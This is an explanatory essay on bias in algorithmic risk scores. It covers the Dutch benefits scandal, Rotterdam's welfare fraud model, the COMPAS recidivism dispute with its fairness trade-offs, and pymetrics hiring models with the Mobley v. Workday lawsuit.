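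The model selected applications for checking, but officials made those demands. They also asked for documents, stopped payments and decided which parents to label as guilty of intent or gross negligence, a label that could bar parents from paying in instalments. Officials targeted some parents as a group because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used, and this did not require a score.

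Until 2019 the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full contribution had to repay the entire benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove payment of €500 of their own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. If the law had reclaimed only the unsupported part, a wrongly flagged family would still have faced an unfair investigation, but probably not financial ruin.

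Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the affair in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021). Braun and colleagues say that the extent of its role remains unclear. At the least, it made foreign nationals more likely to enter a process that treated people brutally. If officials' wrongful findings then went back into the training data, they would also have falsely confirmed the model's predictions.

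### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, and the recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion, according to the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament's finance committee. Victims receive at least €30,000, and those who completed the full assessment received about €40,400 on average. Just over €1.7 billion of the total had gone to this basic compensation.

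The recovery office also made many mistakes. In its quick first check, it rejected 14,805 parents whom it later recognised as victims after a full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims. Courts set the office 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them.

Parents can also claim for further damage, such as harm to their health. By March 2026, about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had a settlement or decision. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these claims was settling about 300 a month in September and would need to settle at least 675 a month to finish on time. By October, the government no longer looked able to meet its target of completing financial compensation by the end of 2027. In Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026),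 the responsible junior minister, Sandra Palmen, puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million. The budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

The bill may grow further, because a judgment published on 25 November 2026 holds the state liable for the harm that one victim's children suffered. Three members of parliament have put questions to the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

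### Rotterdam's fraud score

Outsiders know far more about a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam handed over its code and model. The city also accidentally released most of the training data inside a web page that displayed a chart. Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED published their analysis in 2023.

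The consulting firm Accenture helped build Rotterdam's model, a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. The model had 500 trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their combined output was a score between 0 and 1.

The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and about 20 measures of language, but not race, ethnicity or place of birth. Caseworkers' opinions supplied 54 of the inputs. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a copy of one of the WIRED articles, explains that the system turned a written comment into a 1 and a blank box into a 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

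### How the cases got into the training data

The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. About half of them had broken the rules, compared with about 21% of a random sample of Rotterdam's recipients. The city had picked some people to investigate at random, some after anonymous tips, and some through themed checks, such as checks of single men in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues warn that this selection could create false differences between groups, as the tips about women did in the invented city. They don't know which groups it affected, because Rotterdam would not say how it had selected each person.

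Young people were nearly absent. A representative sample would have contained about 880 people under 27, but the training data had 52. Age was nevertheless the model's most important feature, and the youngest people got the highest scores. If half of those 52 had broken the rules, chance alone would leave a 95% range from about 36% to 64%. (Scores also fell steadily with age among older people, so the whole pattern can't rest on those 52 cases.)

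The training data also gave the same label to people who cheated deliberately and people who filled in a form wrongly. Recipients must promptly report changes in their finances and living situation, and many don't understand how. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on forms, the model will score them as more likely to commit fraud.

### Which traits raised the score

To measure the effect of a single trait, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the data that differed only in that trait. For language, they recorded everyone as having poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other. Collier had used the same test at St George's, but this one covered thousands of people. People were 2.2 times as likely to fall into the high-risk group with poor Dutch as with good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely when recorded as women as when recorded as men. When everyone was recorded as a migrant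 mother, more than five times as many people fell into the high-risk group as when everyone was recorded as a single Dutch man.

WIRED showed how such effects add up by changing a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, step by step, into "Sara", an invented single mother. The city could investigate anyone ranked above 27,000.

| Change to the profile | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 16,815 |
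| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

None of these changes involves doing anything wrong. The last one, money trouble, puts her over the threshold, although it is a normal reason to be on welfare. The same man also ends up above 27,000 if he speaks Arabic and no Dutch, shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and has a caseworker who doubts he will find a job.

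These tests are limited because some of the altered profiles describe people who would be very unusual in real life, such as a person over 60 with a small child. The city also withheld the outcomes of its investigations, so the researchers could not check whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. Even with those outcomes, they could have concluded little without knowing how the city had chosen whom to investigate.

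Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If that means it found 50% more breaches, then about 32 of every 100 people it flagged would have broken the rules, compared with 21 of every 100 picked at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but about two-thirds of the people the model flagged would still have done nothing wrong.

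An investigation could be an ordeal even for people who had done nothing wrong. Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman whom the model flagged in 2021, had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The city took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing. The model's flags led to around 1,000 investigations a year, out of up to 6,000 in total.

### The city's reply

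Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said that human consultants always assessed the people the model flagged and made the final decision about their benefits. That protects people from losing money because of a score alone, but they still have to go through the investigation. It also doesn't correct the records, since the consultants only see the people the city selects for investigation.

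Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions, that it had changed the selection of variables four times, and that the model could never be completely free of bias. It also came to see the Dutch-language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. In 2021, the year the model was suspended, a member of the city government had insisted that there was no bias in the input or the output.

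The suspension followed a critical report by the city's Court of Audit. By 2023 Rotterdam was choosing people for investigation at random while it worked on a replacement. Random selection finds fewer breaches per investigation than a good model would, but it treats groups alike and produces unbiased records, which the old model lacked.

### Other European welfare scores

The "fraudescorekaart", a spreadsheet that the Dutch employment agency made available to municipalities more than two decades ago, was far simpler than Rotterdam's 500-tree model. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* says that municipalities used it to score hundreds of thousands of people, although no evidence supported its variables and weights. The Netherlands phased it out nationally in 2020, but some municipalities kept using other software with the same scoring built in. NL Times (2026) reported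 that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, France's social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. Without an audit, the agency could not have known whether the model discriminated, though the lack of one doesn't prove that it did.

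Amnesty found that the Danish welfare authority's fraud models risk discriminating against disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes, according to Digital Watch's *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system*. The authority's data unit sends flagged cases to municipalities. Copenhagen selects only 13% of them for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). If nobody investigates the other 87%, there will be no record of whether the models were right about them.

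## Unequal errors: risk scores in criminal courts

Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of its fraud investigations, so nobody outside the city could count how often its model flagged innocent people in each group. Researchers can do this for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists obtained thousands of these scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. People still disagree about whether the results show that the score is biased.

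### The score and its uses

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, reported that COMPAS draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. Defendants answer the questions themselves, or staff fill in the answers from criminal records.

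The company keeps its exact calculations secret. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to researchers who had matched COMPAS's accuracy with only two features, most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. (Needs here means things like housing, work and drug treatment, which help staff to plan support.)

A defendant gets separate scores from 1 to 10 for different risks, such as the risk of committing any new offence or a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

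Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, a judge used them at sentencing, which led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them among the reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

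Loomis argued that he couldn't test the formula's accuracy because it was secret, and that it improperly took his sex into account. An expert witness said courts did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin. The state's high court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. It allowed judges to keep considering the scores, but ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the court required written warnings about their limitations.

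### ProPublica's count

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica explains that it obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in just under 4% of the 400 cases it checked. It counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, not counting traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

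The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants, of whom 6,150 were Black or white. Medium and high scores both counted as a flag for higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

The score flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

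Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### The reply from Northpointe and others

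Northpointe calculated what share of the people COMPAS had flagged had a new arrest. In ProPublica's table, 1,369 of the 2,174 flagged Black defendants (63%) and 505 of the 854 flagged white defendants (59%) had one. A flag therefore indicated a nearly equal chance of a new arrest for both groups, and if anything slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, using all three risk levels. Among people with low scores, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants were arrested again, compared with 56% and 53% for medium scores and 75% and 73% for high scores. A score is calibrated between groups when, as here, people with the same score have about the same chance of the outcome in each group. They also found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with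 an AUC of 0.70 for Black and 0.69 for white defendants.

Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for testing the scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed them for people on supervision after a conviction. But Broward County was using them on people awaiting trial, so the criticism applies at least as much to the county. They also objected to merging medium and high scores. In their own analysis, the false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants with the scores merged, and 14% and 5% when only high scores counted as a flag. The second gap is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. Flores and colleagues therefore confirmed the disparity that ProPublica had found, but disputed that it amounted to bias.

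COMPAS did much worse on their standard when ProPublica compared women with men. Among people it rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, so the label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The disparity complicates Loomis's objection, because a formula that ignores sex can treat women more harshly than their records justify.

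### Why both sides can be right

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "both were right" because they were measuring different things. Chouldechova's paper shows exactly how the measures are connected. Take a group of N people, and define four quantities:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score flagged.
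- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score flagged.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest.

The number of correct flags is N × p × TPR, and the number of false flags is N × (1 − p) × FPR. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. This gives

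N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the base rate, p, can differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In both, the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend (TPR), and 60% of the people it flags reoffend (PPV). In the first group 500 people reoffend, and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so the score also flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group 300 people reoffend. The score flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%.

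In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (63%) and TPR (72%) for white defendants as it had for Black defendants, the false positive rates would still have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would have remained.

Those base rates are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people without a full two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. A corrected version of the data has 6,216 people instead of 7,214. If the 998 people removed were all reoffenders, as the nature of the mistake suggests, the overall base rate falls from 45% to 36%. The mistake can't have created the gap in false positive rates, because those rates are calculated only from people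 who did not reoffend. But it did make the score look more accurate than it was. If the 998 had scores like those of other reoffenders, about 52% of flags were correct, not 61%.

### The general result and its exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result for scores without a cut-off. Say each score is a probability, and let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If the score is calibrated, the average score across a whole group must equal its base rate:

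(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

With a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. With a base rate of 30%, x must equal 3/7 of (1 − y). If both groups have the same x and the same y, both equations hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score predicts everyone's outcome perfectly.

So a calibrated score can give both groups the same averages only if their base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Chouldechova's formula, which applies to a single cut-off, has a slightly wider exception. If everyone flagged goes on to reoffend, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the score misses half the reoffenders. No real court score comes close to flagging only people who reoffend.

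The results rule out exact equality but not compromise. Chouldechova found that letting PPV differ moderately between the groups allows a wide range of error rates. To give Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants in ProPublica's table, a score would need a PPV of about 70% for Black defendants, compared with 59% for white defendants. The court would do this by requiring a higher score to flag a Black defendant than a white one. If it required equal PPV and equal false positive rates instead, the score would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

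### Which error matters more

A judge deciding whether to release someone can use a calibrated score to estimate how likely that person is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. In Broward County, that chance was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, even though the flags were equally reliable on average for both groups.

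The harm from each kind of error also depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag means detention, a false positive can jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble, while a false negative can release someone who goes on to hurt people. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as a false positive. But if a flag brings drug treatment or help finding work, as the report on Loomis recommended, white defendants in Broward County were more likely to miss out.

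Either measure can mislead if a court relies on it alone. A score could ignore everything except race, giving every Black defendant 51% and every white defendant 39%. It would be perfectly calibrated on ProPublica's data, and a cut-off of 50% would flag every Black defendant and no white ones. (Flores and colleagues would have caught this, because they also tested how well COMPAS ranks people within each group.)

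False positive rates can also mislead, because arresting more harmless people can lower them. In the invented group where the score wrongly flagged 200 of 500 people, the police could arrest another 500 harmless people for trivial offences. If all of them got low scores and none reoffended, the false positive rate would drop from 40% to 20%, even though the same 200 people would still be wrongly flagged and 500 others would have an arrest record.

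For violent crime, most flags are false whatever the defendant's race. In ProPublica's data, only 20% of the people whom COMPAS flagged for violence were arrested for a new violent crime. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) explains why using the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders who are flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. A flag multiplies the odds that a person will reoffend by this ratio, which was about 1.9 for COMPAS's violence score in Broward County. If 5% of defendants commit a new violent offence, the odds are 1 to 19 before the flag and about 1 to 10 after it, so roughly nine in ten flags are false. For half the flags to be correct at that rate of offending, the ratio would have to be 19.

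A developer can't fix this by recalibrating the score, which means rescaling it so that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Rescaling leaves everyone in the same order, so the equivalent cut-off on the new scale selects the same people. Recalibration could still help a judge, who would see "9%" instead of "high risk".

### Arrests as a record of crime

Both sides checked COMPAS against new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people counted as non-reoffenders may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

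Using arrests to measure reoffending would matter less if the police caught the same share of reoffenders in each group. If 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and only half in the second, the recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A score that predicts arrests well will rate the first group as riskier, and some of the second group's apparent false positives will be correct predictions about people who reoffended but were not caught. Broward County has no separate record of who committed crimes, so its data cannot reveal such a difference.

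*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) responds to critics who say that fairness adjustments endanger the public by making risk scores less accurate. It argues that if arrests are a biased record of crime, a score that predicts arrests less well is not necessarily worse at predicting crime. That is true, but a score could also get worse at predicting both, and nobody can tell from arrest records which has happened.

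They also say that there are reliable figures on who gets arrested, but not on who commits crimes. This is a little too strong, because national surveys also ask victims about their attackers, though no survey can identify which Broward defendants reoffended. Arrest figures are probably more distorted for some offences than for others. Drug arrests depend heavily on where the police look, as the Oakland records suggest, while violent crimes more often have a victim who reports them. Flores and colleagues found a gap in arrests for violent crimes too, with 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants arrested, so uneven drug enforcement can't be the whole explanation. But police clear fewer than half of violent crimes, so these figures may also be distorted.

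### Whether base rates excuse the result

The base rates explain why a calibrated score makes unequal errors. Flores and colleagues also argue that the difference is no sign of bias in the score, because it describes "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system". If the difference comes from heavier policing, the score reproduces discrimination by the police. If Black defendants do reoffend more often because they are poorer or have more trouble finding work, the prediction may be correct, but those who stay out of trouble are still more likely to be wrongly rated high risk because their group has a higher rate.

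*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tries to trace these causes by treating the score as one stage among several and studying how long people go before reoffending, not just whether they reoffend within two years. It wrongly describes ProPublica as finding unequal errors "despite similar reoffending rates", when the rates in the data were 51% and 39%. The mistake makes COMPAS look worse than it was, because if the rates had been equal, a calibrated score could also have had equal error rates.

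COMPAS does not use race, so two people with identical answers get identical scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai nevertheless argue that race itself raises the scores. Comparing defendants who were similar in other respects, they estimate that the average Black defendant's score is 12% to 19% higher than the rest, and the average Hispanic defendant's is 5% to 9% higher. These differences must come from answers that the comparison did not hold constant. Some of those answers may be proxies for race and others may be good predictors of crime, but the estimate doesn't separate them.

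They also report that models like COMPAS make bias worse, but their result is good evidence only about copying scores with a cut-off. In their data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to get a score of 6 or more. A logistic regression trained on those records to imitate COMPAS raised this to 2.66, exaggerating the gap much as the program that copied a college's selectors did. They call the records COMPAS's training data, but these were scores that the finished tool had already given to people in Broward County. The result therefore doesn't show that COMPAS is more biased than the data Northpointe built it from.

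In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A county could remove the gap in false positives by wrongly flagging 45% of white defendants too, but this would not help any Black defendant. Detaining people for crimes they might commit is controversial whatever their race, because it arguably fails to respect them as people responsible for their own choices. Narayanan therefore treats unequal error rates as a symptom that should prompt examination of the whole process, including whether defendants can understand and challenge their scores. Loomis knew his scores but could not check how they were calculated, because Northpointe kept the formula secret.

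## From a score to a rejection: averages, shared vendors and human review

The judge who sentenced Loomis read the COMPAS scores together with the rest of the file. A job applicant with a low score may never have their application read, because many employers use scores to decide which applications anyone looks at. The harm from a biased score then depends on where the employer sets the cut-off, how many other employers buy from the same vendor, and whether a person checks the applicants who score below the cut-off.

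### One set of scores, four cut-offs

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups take a test. Both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but group two's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. This difference is small enough that a random member of group two would still outscore a random member of group one 44% of the time.

| Cut-off passes | Group one passing | Group two passing | Impact ratio |
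|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of group one | 900 | 860 | 0.96 |
| 50% of group one | 500 | 421 | 0.84 |
| 30% of group one | 300 | 234 | 0.78 |
| 10% of group one | 100 | 69 | 0.69 |

The same test passes the four-fifths rule with the second cut-off and fails it with the third. The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end, so a small shift in the average matters most among the highest scores. Measured in people, the gap shrinks from 79 with the second cut-off to 31 with the last, although the last has by far the worst ratio.

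A vendor that tests its model at one cut-off therefore can't promise much about an employer that uses another.

### Scoring how people play games

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence of what happens once employers start using a score. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

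Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that are supposed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. The models don't use résumés or names. To build a model, pymetrics asks at least 50 of the client's current employees in that job to play the same games, then trains a classifier to tell them apart from random people in its database. An applicant who plays the way the employees do gets a high score. Schellmann described résumé screeners that use the same method, but compare words instead of game play.

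A score above 0.5 means "recommend". On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants.

The company also tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 audit by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the procedure. After training a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with an equal share from each racial and gender group. It searches for the set of game measurements that predicts well with the least difference between groups. The company says it launches a model only if every group's impact ratio is at least 0.8 both when the top half of players pass and when the top 30% pass.

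Wilson and colleagues examined the source code and data and found that the software did what pymetrics said it did and had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and tampering. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The other four say the company did not alter the audit's methods or results.

### One average for 1,746 positions

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.80 needed to pass the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar analysis in 2023 and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under American law.

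Bommasani and colleagues argue that this is the wrong calculation, because the American guidelines apply the test to each job. So they tested the positions separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. That left 772 positions where they could compare Black applicants with the group with the highest selection rate. In 136 of them (17.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

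With so many tests, some of those 136 positions will be false alarms. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold designed to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the flagged positions on average. This left 82 positions, or 10.6%.

Luck probably explains little of the 10.6%. The test compares each group with whichever group did best, and when a position has few applicants, the best group may owe its lead partly to luck. But that would raise the count for every group, and only 0.8% of positions failed the test for Hispanic applicants and 0.5% for white applicants. Hispanic applicants were about as numerous as Black applicants.

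The failing positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 26% of the total, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have passed, or about 29 in every 100.

A smaller share of positions, 5.3%, failed for Asian applicants, but many more people were affected. These positions received 115,317 applications from Asian applicants, and 29,320 more of them would have passed at the top group's rate. Failures by gender were much rarer, at 1.75% of positions for women and 0.1% for men.

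### How pooling hides the gap

Pooling results can hide a disparity, most simply when opposite disparities cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall recommendation rates for men and women could be identical.

But pooling can hide a disparity even if every position disadvantages the same group. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, and the second is easier to get.

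| | Black applicants passing | White applicants passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job one | 40 of 100 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Job two | 240 of 400 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 280 of 500 (56%) | 320 of 500 (64%) | 0.875 |

The pass rates for each job fail the four-fifths test, but the combined rates pass it. This is because most of the Black applicants applied for the job with the higher pass rates, which raises their overall average without helping them against the white applicants they were competing with.

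Dilution matters too. A gap of 29 percentage points on 26% of applications comes to only about 7.5 points when averaged over all of them, which is too small to fail the test. Grouping the positions by occupation, such as sales or management, also hid the problem almost everywhere. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. (The official example for New York City's audit law also appears to merge data from different employers.)

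Pooling makes sense for judging whether a vendor's product lowers Black applicants' chances across the whole market. But an applicant for an engineering job competes only with the other people who applied for it, and a high pass rate for warehouse work at another company doesn't help that applicant.

### Passing the test and failing in use

Every model in the study came from a company that says it tests all its models for adverse impact, and the auditors had confirmed that its software did so. Dozens of positions still failed. The two studies are consistent because Wilson and colleagues examined only the tests run before launch.

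Those tests use a balanced sample of people who have played the games for all sorts of jobs, but the applicants for one job are a different population. Suppose a model favours fast, cautious players, and speed and caution are equally common among Black and white players in pymetrics's database. If an employer recruits its white applicants mainly from engineering courses and its Black applicants mainly through a general jobs website, the two groups may play differently, and the model's ratio could fall from 0.95 in testing to below 0.8. Nobody has shown that this happened at pymetrics, but a test on past players can't rule it out.

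The company says it also retests models on real applicants after launch, but the audit did not cover this claim. The later results suggest that any such retesting did not catch and correct every failing position.

The cut-off may matter here as well. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some clients divide the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", or into five bands. An employer with too many applicants may interview only the top band. The study counts everyone above 0.5 as a success, so it would miss a disparity that arises only at a higher cut-off, where the invented test's disparity was greatest.

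### What the pymetrics data leave out

Only 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because employers could choose not to let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applicants and positions because they had to leave out so many. That seems right for the number of people, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who answered differ from those who didn't.

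The study also applies an American legal test to a worldwide pool of applicants. Only 16% were recorded as living in the United States, more than half had no country recorded, and the most common city was London. Title VII may therefore not apply to many of the positions that failed the test.

The researchers had no data on how well anyone did the job, so they can't say whether the models picked good workers, or whether another model would have served the employer equally well with a smaller disparity. An American employer could still defend the disparity in one of the 82 positions by showing that the game scores are related to the job.

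### Rejected by everyone

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many employers use the same or similar algorithms. An applicant who fails with one employer may then fail with the others for the same reason. The company pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one employer. Somebody who applied to two companies with the same model received the same score twice, possibly without knowing it.

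Bommasani and colleagues measured the share of applicants the models rejected for every job they applied for. It was 10% among people who made four applications and 4% among those who made ten.

To judge these figures, they calculated how often it would happen if each position decided independently. If an applicant tries positions with rejection rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability of failing all k of them is

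r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Averaging this probability over all the applicants gives the baseline. As a rough illustration, suppose every position rejects half its applicants, which is more than the 42% that pymetrics models rejected on average. Then 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and 0.1% of those who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten. The observed rates were higher than the researchers' own baseline for every number of applications.

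They also ran a simulation, which isn't possible in the same way with human recruiters. They had pymetrics score 939 of its past applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs those people had never applied for. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of the models. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

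The data contain few people with long runs of rejections. Some 84% of applicants made only one application through pymetrics, and just 522 made exactly ten, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people. The 10% figure rests on far more, since 35,712 people made four applications. (Most of them had presumably applied for other jobs elsewhere, which the data can't show.)

It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor, because weak applicants would fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of passing with any employer and the other half have a 20% chance. Even with no shared algorithm, employers would reject 50% of applications, and 21% of people who applied to four employers would fail all four times, compared with 6% if everyone had a 50% chance. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent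 measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding.

Bommasani and colleagues try to address this problem by comparing their results with data from Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. But Kline, Rose and Walters had designed their applications to be equally appealing, so there were no strong and weak applicants to produce long runs of success and failure. Real applicants to the same companies might well have shown an excess too. An applicant rejected by one employer will also be rejected by another that uses the same model with the same cut-off, but the study doesn't show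 how much of the remaining excess is due to the shared vendor.

Even accurate scores can do more damage when many employers share them. An applicant misjudged by one employer can try another if each makes its own mistakes, but if they all rely on the same mistaken score, they will all reject the applicant, and none will have any reason to notice the mistake.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now considering whether a vendor can be liable for scores that hundreds of employers use. Workday sells software that companies use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) recounts that Mobley alleges he applied for more than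 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down. Four other people over 40 say they each submitted hundreds of applications, almost all without success.

Workday denies the claims. It says its tools look only at qualifications. In a statement that American Bazaar quotes, it also says the tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". No court has found that the tools discriminate.

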